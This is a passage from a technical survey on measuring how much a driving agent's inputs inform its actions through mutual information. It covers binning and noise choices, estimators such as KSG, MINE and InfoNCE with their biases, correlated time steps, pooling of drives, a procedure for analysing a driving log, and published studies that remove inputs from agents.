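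This calculation never uses the states, so it cannot show which parts of the state an agent responds to. It measures how varied the actions are, and even a comparison of agents by this measure can depend on the bins. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 900 with 3 bits and another earns 600 with 1.8 bits. The second agent earns more per bit, 333 against 300. If each agent has one continuous control, halving the width of the bins adds about 1 bit to both, and the first agent then earns more per bit, 225 against 214.

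In the experiment, an agent called SPAC earned the most reward per bit in five of eight tasks. It might well keep its lead with narrower bins, because it held some of its controls constant, and a constant has zero entropy at any bin width.

The researchers also tested stochastic versions of the policies. They sampled 1,000 actions in every state, used the same kind of bins to estimate the entropy of the action given the state, and subtracted it from the overall entropy of the actions. Once the bins are much narrower than the spread of the policy's noise, halving them adds the same amount to both entropies, so the difference stops growing. A different agent, LZ-SAC, did best in most tasks in this test. The measure may not be the only reason for this change, because random actions also affect how much reward the agents earn.

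### The dispute over deterministic networks

A similar problem caused a dispute about information inside neural networks. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and measured how much information each layer carried about the network's input. The value rose early in training and later fell. One hypothesis was that this fall, called compression, explains why networks do well on new data. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues objected that the true value is generally infinite unless the network adds noise. When they spaced the bins differently, the compression disappeared in most layers. At the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, which is just $\log_2$ of the 4,096 inputs in the dataset. In *Estimating Information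 Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed that the binned value tracks how tightly a layer's outputs cluster, which is a real property of the network but not its mutual information with the input. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Nothnagel and Geiger avoided infinite values by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. They trained 375 such networks and often observed compression, but it was not consistently associated with better performance on new data.

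The mutual information estimated from a driving log has a ceiling, like the 12 bits that Saxe and colleagues found. If the bins are so narrow that each of the 36,000 steps in an hour of driving falls in its own bin, the estimate for any deterministic policy will be $\log_2 36{,}000$, or about 15.1 bits.

### Ways to get a finite value

If a policy acts randomly when it drives, an analyst can use **the policy's own noise**. The value then measures how well the inputs predict what this agent does. If the steering policy added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the whole observation would carry 4.64 bits about its steering. Halving the standard deviation would raise this to 5.64 bits.

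This approach makes sense only if the noise is part of the agent's normal operation, a condition Goldfeld and colleagues set for their own noisy networks. Many agents act randomly in training to explore and then drive without the noise, so a value computed with it would describe a different agent from the one on the road. Some policies already have bins. The 2026 policy of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues chooses its movements from finite lists, so the analyst doesn't have to invent bins for them. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) applies the same idea to networks that compute with low-precision numbers, where the mutual information can be calculated exactly.

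For a deterministic policy, the analyst can **add noise of a stated physical size** to the logged actions, such as 0.5 degrees of steering. The mutual information then measures how much the inputs reveal about a steering angle that the onlooker can measure only to within about half a degree. In the steering example, the whole observation gives 3.33 bits. The bend adds 3.01 bits if the position is known, and the position adds 2.60 bits if the bend is known, so conditional values can rank the inputs again.

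Saxe and colleagues object to adding noise inside a network because halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's changes the value measured between the layers, even though a linear network still computes the same function. Adding the noise to the steering avoids this problem, since two policies that always steer identically get the same value. The analyst must still say whether the angle is measured at the steering wheel or at the road wheels. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, confusing the two would change the result by 3.9 bits.

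Adding noise does not make the whole-observation value more informative about the inputs, because that value is $h(A+N) - h(N)$, where $N$ is the noise, and both terms can be calculated without the inputs. In an example by Bian and Bollt, functions that scramble their input to very different degrees all get the same value, which depends only on the size of the noise. Making the noise tiny does not help either, because some estimators have a bias on nearly deterministic data that persists as the sample grows. Gorle and Weissman (2026) prove this for a common nearest-neighbour method in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*.

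The analyst can also **choose bins by what matters on the road**, for example by sorting braking into none, gentle, hard and emergency. The measure then shows which inputs predict the type of braking, and no input can score more than 2 bits. However, an input that only adjusts the force within one category can score zero even though the policy relies on it. For steering, bins of sideways movement may be better than bins of degrees, because half a degree of steering moves a car much further sideways in one second on a motorway than in a car park.

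Bin boundaries should be based on the road rather than on the logged actions. If ten bins each contain a tenth of the logged actions, the mutual information between the whole observation and the binned action is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, for every deterministic policy with continuous actions.

### The 700-bit limit in a driving policy

Engineers can also use noise to limit the information that passes through a policy. Goff, Hogan and colleagues did this in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) with a policy for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. One network condenses camera images into a set of numbers, and another uses the numbers from the last two seconds to choose a curvature and an acceleration.

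One of Goff and colleagues' simulators redraws recorded footage as it would look from a different position. The redrawn images contain distortions that depend on how far the simulated car is from the recorded one, and a policy can exploit these to predict the correct action. To discourage this, they added Gaussian noise to the first network's output during training, which limited that output to roughly 700 bits.

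The limit comes from the formula for a *Gaussian channel*, a standard model of sending a number through noise. Let the number $S$ have variance $P$ and the noise $N$ have variance $\sigma^2$. The receiver gets $S+N$, which carries $h(S+N) - h(N)$ bits about $S$. For a given variance, a Gaussian variable has the highest possible differential entropy, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \times \text{variance})$. Since $S+N$ has variance $P+\sigma^2$,

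$$I(S;S+N) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e(P+\sigma^2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio $P/\sigma^2$ is the *signal-to-noise ratio*. In the steering example it was $25/0.25 = 100$, which gives the 3.33 bits. A ratio of 3 gives 1 bit and a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits, so a network could reach a limit of 700 bits with 700 independent numbers that each have a ratio of 3, or with 350 at a ratio of 15.

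This limit is a capacity, the most information that could pass through, not a measure of relevance. It limits how much information the first network's output can carry about the images, and most of that information may not affect the driving. It also doesn't distinguish between lane lines, other cars and the simulator's distortions. Suppose the distortions reveal the car's sideways displacement to the nearest 10 centimetres, within 4 metres either way. That is about 80 possible values, or 6.3 bits, less than 1% of the limit. A network could therefore stay well within 700 bits and still use the distortions to steer.

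The policy that Goff and colleagues trained in this simulator passed all 24 lane-centring tests and all 20 lane-change tests in a different simulator, where it could not have relied on the same distortions. But they compared training methods, so their results don't show how much the noise contributed. Finding out would require training the same policy without the noise and repeating the tests.

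## Which estimators work on driving data, and how large are their errors?

Sorting actions into bins or adding noise to them keeps the mutual information finite, but an analyst still has to estimate it from a limited log. This is easier if the analyst can query the policy for its action probabilities. An analyst with only a log usually counts how often values occur together, compares distances between similar moments, or trains a neural network. All three methods assume independent samples, but successive moments of driving depend strongly on each other.

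Papers on estimation mostly use natural logarithms, which give mutual information in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Below, the estimators' formulas are in nats and most results are in bits.

### Counting in bins

The simplest method sorts the input and the action into bins and counts. If $n_{ij}$ of the $N$ time steps fall into input bin $i$ and action bin $j$, and $n_i$ and $m_j$ are the totals for each bin, the estimate is

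$$\hat{I} = \sum_{ij} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,m_j}.$$

This estimate has two systematic errors, as Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger explain in *Estimating Mutual Information*. The bins discard detail, which lowers the value. The calculation also uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities, which raises the value on average because chance patterns in the log look like dependence. To a first approximation, the second error is

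$$\frac{K_{XA} - K_X - K_A + 1}{2N} \text{ nats},$$

where $K_{XA}$ is the number of occupied combinations of input bin and action bin, and $K_X$ and $K_A$ are the numbers of occupied input bins and action bins. The formula follows from a result that George Miller published in 1955: an entropy computed from frequencies in $K$ bins is too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats. Mutual information is $H(X) + H(A) - H(X,A)$. The joint entropy usually has by far the most bins, so its error is the largest, and subtracting an entropy that is too low makes the result too high.

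Suppose an irrelevant input has 30 bins, the action has 91 possible values, and every combination occurs at least once in an hour of driving. With 36,000 independent time steps, the bias is 2,610/72,000 nats, or about 0.05 bits. For an irrelevant yes-or-no input, it is only about 0.002 bits. The bias favours inputs with many bins, and the irrelevant 30-bin input would rank above the pedestrian input from the earlier example, which cannot score more than 0.0114 bits.

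An analyst can subtract the estimated bias, but Kraskov and colleagues warn that this first correction is often not enough. Binning also becomes impractical for groups of inputs. With ten bins per variable, an action and three inputs have 10,000 combinations of bins, and adding six more inputs raises that to ten billion.

### Comparing distances

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced a method without bins in 2004, now known as KSG after their initials. It treats two time steps as neighbours if both their inputs and their actions are similar. For each time step, the analyst finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two steps is the larger of the difference in input and the difference in action. The analyst then counts the other steps whose input alone is closer than this distance, $n_x$, and those whose action alone is closer, $n_a$. The estimate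 is

$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_a+1) \big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all time steps, and $\psi$ is the *digamma function*, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

If the input is highly informative about the action, few steps have similar inputs but different actions, or similar actions but different inputs, so both counts are small. For a log of 10,000 steps with $k = 3$, the estimate is about 1.35 bits if both counts are always 99 and about 3.36 bits if they are always 49.

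Kraskov and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4 for most purposes. In their tests on independent variables, the estimates were zero to within statistical errors of about 0.001 nats or less, although they had no proof that this always holds. The method failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results once they took logarithms of both variables, which doesn't change the true mutual information. A driving analyst might do the same with gaps between vehicles, which are often short and occasionally very long.

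KSG is less accurate when dependence is strong, because it assumes that data points are spread evenly within the small box around each point. If the input almost determines the action, the points lie along a thin curve and most of the box is empty. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan proved in 2015 that the number of samples KSG needs for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The estimate also cannot exceed $\psi(N) - \psi(k+1)$, because at least $k-1$ other steps are closer in input, at least $k-1$ are closer in action, and one of these counts must be at least $k$. For an hour of driving and $k = 3$, this limit is 13.3 bits. A single input rarely carries close to that much information about the action, but the whole observation can carry more if the policy is nearly deterministic.

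Mutual information is also harder to estimate for large groups of inputs. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) cites a result that KSG's bias shrinks at least as fast as roughly $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the total number of dimensions in the input and action. At that rate, halving the bias takes four times as much data for one input and one action ($d = 2$), and about a thousand times as much for $d = 10$.

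KSG also needs a distance between actions, which a choice such as "brake" or "change lane" does not have. Brian Ross adapted the method to this case in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (2014). For each time step, the analyst finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour in input among the $N_a$ steps with the same action, and then counts how many steps with any action lie within that distance. If this count is $m$, the estimate is

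$$\hat{I} = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \big\langle \psi(N_a) + \psi(m) \big\rangle.$$

Suppose an agent brakes in half of 10,000 steps. If the gap determines whether it brakes, a braking step's nearest neighbours are nearly all braking steps, so $m$ equals $k$ and the estimate is $\log 2$ nats, or 1 bit. If the gap is irrelevant, only about half the neighbours have the same action, so the analyst has to search through about $2k$ neighbours to find $k$ that do. Then $m$ is about $2k$, the terms roughly cancel, and the estimate is near zero. An action that occurs $k$ times or fewer has no $k$-th neighbour with the same action, so the analyst has to merge rare actions or leave them out.

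### Training a network

MINE, which Belghazi and others introduced in 2018, trains a neural network called a *critic* to distinguish real pairs of inputs and actions from random ones. The critic $T$ gives each pair a score, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[T(X,A)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{T(X,A)}\big].$$

To form random pairs, the analyst matches each input with an action from a randomly chosen time step. If both averages are exact, the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, and it equals the true value if the critic's score is the pointwise information. In the red-light example, the best critic assigns a score of $\log 1.8$ to braking on red or driving on green, and $\log 0.2$ to the other pairs. The estimate is then 0.368 nats, which equals the earlier 0.53 bits. A half-trained critic whose scores are half as large gives 0.43 bits.

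With limited data, the averages are not exact and a critic can memorise pairs from the log, which can make the estimate too high. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) addresses this by training the critic on 9,000 samples and computing the estimate on another 1,000. It also gives error bars and marks some fits as unreliable.

InfoNCE, a related method also from 2018, trains the critic to identify which of the $K$ actions in a batch belongs to a given input. Its estimate cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256.

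McAllester and Stratos showed in 2020 that all methods face a limit of this kind. If a lower bound on mutual information is to hold with high confidence for any distribution, it cannot be much larger than the order of $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. For example, if there are $N^2$ equally likely situations, each with its own action, the mutual information is $2\log N$. More than half the time, a driving log of $N$ samples would contain no repeated situation, so it would look like a log from a world with infinitely many situations. A method can return a higher number only by assuming something about the distribution. The limit is well above the mutual information between the action and most single inputs, so it mainly affects estimates for whole observations.

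### Benchmark results

Researchers test estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information they know. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tested nine estimators on 40 such problems with 10,000 samples each. Most problems in which both variables were single numbers were easy. Binning the data was not viable when the two variables had four or more dimensions in total.

KSG worked well in low and moderate dimensions but was less accurate when only a few variables mattered. In one set of problems, two pairs of variables each had a correlation of 0.8 and the rest were noise. KSG's estimate was about 70% of the true value with five variables on each side, and about 10% with 25 on each side. The neural estimators remained stable. Driving observations resemble these problems, since an agent may respond to only two or three of 31 vehicles. This result favours KSG for small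 groups of inputs and a trained critic for large ones.

*On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) shows how much estimates can differ between methods. It compares six estimators on Gaussian data with 5,000 samples. The table lists the paper's average estimates, converted to bits.

| Gaussian problem | True value | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
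| 5 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 25 dimensions | 1.86 | 0.26 | 1.95 |
| 50 dimensions | 2.34 | 0.89 | 2.70 |

A newer benchmark, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), has harder problems, with true values from 0 to 10 nats (about 14 bits). It concluded that there is "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics in low dimensions, particularly for high values, and needed less computation. Critics remained accurate with as few as 500 samples if the true value was low, but they could not estimate high values. With one variable on each side, InfoNCE's average error fell from about 3 nats with 100 samples to 1.1 nats with 2,000, and was almost the same with 10,000. Methods based on generative models were better at estimating high values but needed the most data and tended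 to overestimate.

The average error of 1.1 nats includes problems with far higher mutual information than a single driving input usually has, though an error that large would make any ranking of driving inputs useless. KSG's average error was largest, at 2.2 nats or more, when one of the variables was discrete. Another nearest-neighbour method was off by almost 5 nats on these problems, about the same error as always estimating zero. These results are more relevant to driving because some policies choose from a list of actions, and those policies need Ross's version or simple counting.

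These benchmarks all use independent samples, so their errors are probably optimistic for a driving log of the same length.

### How robotics researchers use the estimates

In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) used mutual information between states and actions to select good human demonstrations for training robots. They considered a set of demonstrations good if its actions were varied but predictable from the state. Raw camera images have too many dimensions for KSG, so they first trained networks to compress states and actions into a few numbers. For each demonstration, they then averaged the time steps' contributions to the KSG estimate.

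Hejna and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with quality labels from human experts. On datasets of 40 to 300 demonstrations, KSG was more consistent than MINE and InfoNCE, which performed acceptably on low-dimensional states but much worse on images. Changing KSG's $k$ made little difference. They used only the order of the scores, not their absolute values. They warn that a robot that pauses for a long time gets a high score because its actions are predictable. Waiting at a red light could inflate a car's score in the same way.

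In *MVP-LAM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer a robot's actions from video, then used three methods to estimate how much its internal codes revealed about the true actions. The methods were KSG, MINE and a network trained to predict the action, whose accuracy they converted into a lower bound. Because each method has its own bias and scale, they compared models only within a method and checked whether the order was the same in all three. Their model came first each time. When they paired codes with the wrong actions, the estimates fell sharply, as they should.

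Agreement between the three methods is good evidence against a fault in any one of them, but flawed data can still lead all three to the same wrong order, for example when a log has too few independent moments or an input depends on earlier actions. Lee and colleagues also used KSG on codes with 256 dimensions, well above the range where benchmarks have found it reliable. Neither paper ranks the inputs of a policy, which requires finer distinctions between values that are often small.

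### Time steps that are nearly copies

A car's speed barely changes in a tenth of a second, so each new time step adds little information. If the correlation between successive values is $\rho$ and decays geometrically, the average of $N$ steps is about as precise as an average of

$$N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent values. With $\rho = 0.98$, 10,000 steps are worth about 100 independent ones. That is nearly 17 minutes of driving.

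For mutual information, the equivalent number depends on the input, the action and the estimator, but the effect can be just as serious. For an irrelevant input with ten bins and an action with four, the bias formula gives 0.002 bits with 10,000 independent steps and 0.19 bits with 100.

Nearest-neighbour methods have the same problem. Suppose an analyst pairs the speed of one car with the steering of another car in a different city. Each moment's nearest neighbour is usually the moment just before or after it, because neither the speed nor the steering has changed much. Similar speeds therefore appear to go with similar steering, and KSG returns a positive value for two unrelated cars. In 1986, James Theiler suggested excluding neighbours that are close in time as a remedy for a related problem. In a driving log, the analyst can exclude all neighbours from the same drive.

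Another option is to keep only some of the steps, such as one every 20 seconds. At a correlation of 0.98 per step, steps that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.02. But this would leave 50 of the 10,000 steps and would probably miss a four-second encounter with a pedestrian.

### Empty slots and changing vehicles

The simulator of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues fills empty slots with zeros, which distort distance-based estimates because an empty slot looks very similar to a vehicle half a metre away. The zeros are also exact repeats, and *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses KSG, warns that repeated values give neighbour distances of zero and can cause significant bias. Kraskov and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of noise to break ties, but separating a vehicle's presence from its other properties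 is cleaner.

Let $P$ be 1 if the slot is filled and 0 if it is empty. Because the slot's contents $X$ reveal whether it is filled, the chain rule gives

$$I(X;A) = I(P;A) + p(P{=}1)\,I(X;A \mid P{=}1).$$

Suppose a slot is filled 40% of the time. When it is filled, the agent brakes half the time, and the distance to the vehicle determines whether it does. When it is empty, the agent brakes 10% of the time for other reasons. The vehicle's presence provides about 0.15 bits of information about braking, and its distance adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The analyst can estimate the first part by counting and the second by applying Ross's method to the filled slots only.

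A slot can also switch from one vehicle to another. The driving agents in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) receive data on the eight nearest road users. If such slots are in order of distance, the first may hold the car ahead at one moment and a car in the next lane a moment later. Suppose an agent brakes exactly when the car ahead brakes, which is half the time. The first slot holds that car 70% of the time, and the rest of the time it holds an unrelated car that also brakes half the time. The brake light recorded in the first slot then matches the agent's braking 85% of the time, and the mutual information between the two is 0.39 bits instead of 1.

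The analyst can avoid this by identifying each vehicle's role, such as "nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane", and scoring the roles instead of the slots. The result then describes how the action depends on the car ahead, whichever slot it occupies.

### Camera images

A small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. Distances between such images depend mostly on lighting and background, so two images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present count as close neighbours. The distances also take a lot of computation, so Foresti and colleagues could not run KSG on most of their image problems. KSG did very well in the one image test where they could run it, and they suggest pairing it with a network that first extracts features from the images.

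Compressing an image can remove information about the steering but cannot add any. If the compressed image has low mutual information with the steering, the original image may be irrelevant, or the compression may have removed the relevant details. For example, a network trained to reproduce whole images might preserve the sky and lose a distant brake light.

In a simulator, the analyst can compute the mutual information between the action and the true distance to the car ahead, even for a policy that receives only images. This value measures how well the distance predicts the action, but it doesn't show whether the policy estimates the distance from the pixels.

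### Pooling different drives

An analyst can combine all drives into one dataset or analyse each drive separately and average the results. Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that this choice can change the conclusion. They studied three driving agents with the same network design but different rewards. Each network gives every part of its input an *attention weight*, which controls how much that part contributes to the network's internal summary of the scene. An agent rewarded for following its route gave 33.5% of its attention to the route, compared with 16.4% for an agent that was also penalised for things like getting too close to other vehicles.

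For the second agent, they also measured how attention to other road users changed with collision risk in 50 recorded scenarios of up to eight seconds. Across all 3,676 time steps, the rank correlation between risk and attention was 0.088. When they calculated it within each scenario and then averaged, it was 0.291 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442). Pooling the time steps can hide the relationship because scenarios differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. For example, risk might be high throughout a scenario on a busy street, even though attention to other vehicles is no higher than on a quiet one.

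The two values are not directly comparable, though, because the pooled value includes all 50 scenarios and the average includes only the 31 in which risk varied substantially. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the 19 scenarios with little change to detect. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that the correlation was statistically significant in 80.6% of the 31 scenarios, but that share is too high if the tests treated successive time steps as independent. They also acknowledge that attention weights don't necessarily show what determines the agent's actions.

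Pooling drives before estimating mutual information can hide a relationship or create one. In the lane-and-exit example, the exit stays the same for a whole drive, so within a drive the car's lane determines whether the agent changes lane. The lane then carries 1 bit about the lane change if both lanes are equally common. In a pooled log with equal numbers of left and right exits, it carries 0 bits.

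For the opposite effect, suppose half the log comes from slow city drives, where the agent brakes 50% of the time, and half from fast motorway drives, where it brakes 10% of the time. Within each drive, braking is independent of speed. The pooled log still gives about 0.15 bits of mutual information between speed and braking, because speed indicates the type of road.

Estimating within each drive and then averaging works less well for mutual information than for correlations. Chance correlations can be positive or negative and tend to cancel out, but mutual information computed from frequencies is never negative, so chance can only raise the estimate for an irrelevant input. In a drive of 80 steps, an irrelevant input with ten bins and an action with four would have a bias of about 0.24 bits even if the steps were independent. Averaging over 50 such drives would not reduce this bias. A compromise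 is to group drives by type of road, estimate the mutual information within each group, and report it alongside the pooled value.

### A procedure for a driving log

These problems affect each other, so the order of the steps matters.

1. Choose the features. Define vehicles by their role, separate presence from other properties, and pair each action with the observation that came before it. Put inputs that almost duplicate each other into one group.

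2. Fix the noise scale. Choose the bins for the action, or the size of the added noise, according to what matters on the road. Do this before computing any scores, and use the same choice for every feature.

3. Split the data by episode, meaning one continuous drive. If a critic trains on one moment and the test data contain the moment a tenth of a second later, a critic that has only memorised the log will still appear to work. The training and test data should therefore come from different drives. For nearest-neighbour methods, exclude neighbours from the same drive.

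4. Estimate with two methods that have different weaknesses, such as counting in bins and nearest neighbours. Large groups of inputs need a trained critic as one of the two. Draw conclusions only from the parts of the ranking on which both methods agree.

5. Shuffle whole episodes to find out what score an irrelevant input would get. Pair the inputs from each drive with the actions from another drive, cut the longer one to match, and repeat the estimate several hundred times. This breaks the link between inputs and actions but keeps the slow changes within each. Shuffling individual time steps would remove those slow changes too, and the resulting scores would be too low. A feature's score should be higher than at least 95% of the shuffled scores. With 40 irrelevant features, about two would pass this test by chance, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.

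6. Plant an irrelevant input. Add a signal that cannot have affected the policy, such as the speed of a car from an unrelated log, and treat it like any other feature from the start. It should have about as many distinct values as the real features and change about as slowly. If it ranks above some of them, the log gives no good evidence that those features are related to the action. If it ranks near the top, there is probably a mistake in the analysis.

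7. Report intervals. The usual bootstrap draws episodes at random with replacement, which creates exact copies of some drives and therefore neighbour distances of zero. The *jackknife* avoids this. Divide the episodes into $G$ groups, such as 20, and repeat the estimate with each group left out in turn. If these estimates are $\hat{I}_1, \dots, \hat{I}_G$ and their average is $\bar{I}$, the standard error is

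$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat{I}_g - \bar{I}\big)^2}.$$

Applying the same formula to the difference between two features' scores gives an interval for comparing them. Two features can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably, because leaving out an unusual group of drives may raise or lower both scores together. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the log does not show which feature should rank higher.

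## What have measurements and removal tests on agents found?

Some studies have measured mutual information in traffic, robotics or games, and others have removed inputs from driving agents and recorded what changed. No published study appears to have ranked a trained driving agent's inputs by their mutual information with its actions in a driving log and then tested the ranking by removing inputs.

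### Choosing which vehicles to keep

The closest match to such a study is Waymo's *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of vehicles over the next 15 seconds, using data equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. The network can predict one vehicle's path with or without being given the path another vehicle will take. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these two predictions measures how much the other vehicle's path matters. Averaging it over the paths the other vehicle might take gives the mutual information between the two vehicles' future paths. Tolstaya and colleagues approximated this by averaging over the six most likely paths.

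This score describes a single scene and not a whole log, so a rare encounter can score as highly as a common one.

The researchers tested the score by computing it between the autonomous car and every other vehicle in a scene, which typically contained 10 to 32 cars. They kept only the $N$ highest-scoring vehicles and predicted the autonomous car's path again, then repeated this with the $N$ nearest vehicles. Selecting by mutual information worked better for $N$ up to four. Selecting by distance worked better for larger $N$, possibly because they scored each vehicle separately, so the list could fill up with vehicles that carry the same information, such as several cars in one queue.

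In a second test, all the vehicles stayed visible, but the network predicted the paths of only the highest-scoring ones. This improved its predictions for the autonomous car as long as it included at least the top three.

Both tests measured how well a network predicts the autonomous car, not how the car's own planner responds. A vehicle can help with the prediction even if the planner ignores it. In an example from Tolstaya and colleagues, the method selected two vehicles in parallel lanes as an interacting pair, although they were slowing down for the same traffic light and not reacting to each other.

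### State-action information in a robot arm

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) measured the mutual information between states and actions while a simulated robot arm learned to reach a target. They sorted the distance to the target into 10 bins along each of three axes, giving 1,000 possible states, and each movement into 7 levels per axis, giving 343 possible actions. Over 200,000 training steps, the mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, and the number of steps the arm needed to reach the target fell from about 450 to about 4.

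Much of the initial 0.84 bits could be bias, because it comes from counting only 5,000 steps in a table of 343,000 combinations. The paper doesn't give the number of occupied combinations, which the standard bias formula needs, but its other figures allow a rough calculation that the paper doesn't include.

If the untrained arm moved entirely at random, the true mutual information would be zero. The state entropy in the first 5,000 steps was 3.385 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common states. Each state would occur in about 480 steps, or fewer than one and a half per possible action, which is too few to show how varied the actions are. The estimated entropy of the actions would be about 7.82 bits within each state and about 8.37 bits across all 5,000 steps. The difference of 0.55 bits would look like mutual information.

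If some states were more common than others but the state entropy was the same, the bias would be larger. It would be about 0.7 bits if each state were 23% less common than the one before it. Reid and colleagues report an action entropy of 8.366 bits for this window, almost exactly what random actions would produce, so the true initial value may well have been close to zero.

The bias is much smaller by the end of training. It would be about 0.12 bits if the arm had visited 100 states and tried every action in each. Bias therefore can't explain the reported rise of 2 bits, and the true rise was probably larger. But the paper's figure of 238% growth means little if most of the starting value is bias. The final value of 2.83 bits also mixes the final policy with every earlier version, because each value includes all the earlier steps.

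Reid and colleagues then froze the policy and added noise, this time using windows of 2,000 steps. The paper's text reports that sensor noise reduced the state-action information by 0.058 bits, but a figure caption describes a collapse of the mutual information measures to below 1 bit. A fall of 0.058 bits would be too small to interpret because, according to the bias formula, a loss of about 250 occupied combinations could produce it. The number of different actions the arm used did fall, from about 150 to 61.

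How far the mutual information falls should also depend on which state the log records. If it records the noisy readings that the policy receives, the mutual information need not fall much, because the policy still responds to those readings as before. If it records the arm's true position, the fall should be larger.

The information that each state carried about the next changed more clearly, falling by 1.83 bits under sensor noise and by 0.80 bits under noise in the arm's movements. This might help diagnose a fault, although the detailed results come from one of four training runs. The study treats the state as a single variable, so it doesn't show which parts of the state the arm relied on.

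### Information inside game-playing agents

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured information inside agents that play 16 video games. These agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The two can share one internal representation of the screen or have one each. With separate representations, the actor's representation carried 23% more information about the action than the shared one, and the critic's carried 48% less.

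These percentages come from pairing each action with the representations before and after it, so they reflect both what influenced the action and how the action changed the game. They also describe whole representations rather than individual inputs.

Compressing an image can't add information, but the study's nearest-neighbour estimates sometimes implied that it had. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to underestimates for high-dimensional observations. An analyst who compared a camera image with a single number, such as speed, could therefore rank the image too low.

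They also found that training the critic differently could change how much information the observations themselves carried about future reward, even though the games stayed the same. The critic influenced what the actor learned and therefore which situations it encountered. This is a measured case of the policy changing the state distribution and, with it, the mutual information.

### From covered images to attention weights

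Early removal tests on driving networks were small. *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller* (2017) compared steering networks on camera images with part of the scene covered. The average steering loss was about 0.0002 without the sky, 0.0019 without the roadside and 0.0056 without the road. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) tested a driving policy in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly every time, but if the scenarios were a random sample, 20 successes in 20 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

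Many newer planners are transformers, which calculate attention weights as they run. Researchers have used these weights to estimate which objects matter, because obtaining them takes no extra computation. But later layers may discard the contribution from an object with a high weight, or amplify a small contribution from an object with a low one.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with object removal in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, learned to imitate a rule-based driver from 500,000 scenes. It receives a list of nearby objects along with the road layout, the route and the speed limit, and it returns a planned speed and path. They removed one object at a time and recorded the change in planned speed, $\Delta v$, and the average shift in the planned path, $\Delta d$. The object's relevance is

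$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0 \text{ m/s}},\ \frac{\Delta d}{1.5 \text{ m}}\right),$$

and the object counts as relevant if $R$ exceeds 1. For example, a car whose removal raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres has a relevance of 1.5.

The planner's output changes when the same objects are listed in a different order. In 99% of cases, these changes were at most 2.0 m/s and 1.5 metres, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used those values as thresholds and treated anything smaller as noise. An object that reliably changes the speed by 1.5 m/s, or more than 5 km/h, therefore counts as irrelevant.

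The three methods tested combine the attention weights from the planner's eight layers in different ways. Each method ranks the objects by attention and selects every object above the first sharp drop in the scores. *Recall* is the share of relevant objects that the method selects, and *precision* is the share of selected objects that are relevant. The table shows the best results for the method that adds up all the weights.

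| Measure | Single lane, straight | Several lanes, straight | Single lane, intersection | Several lanes, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

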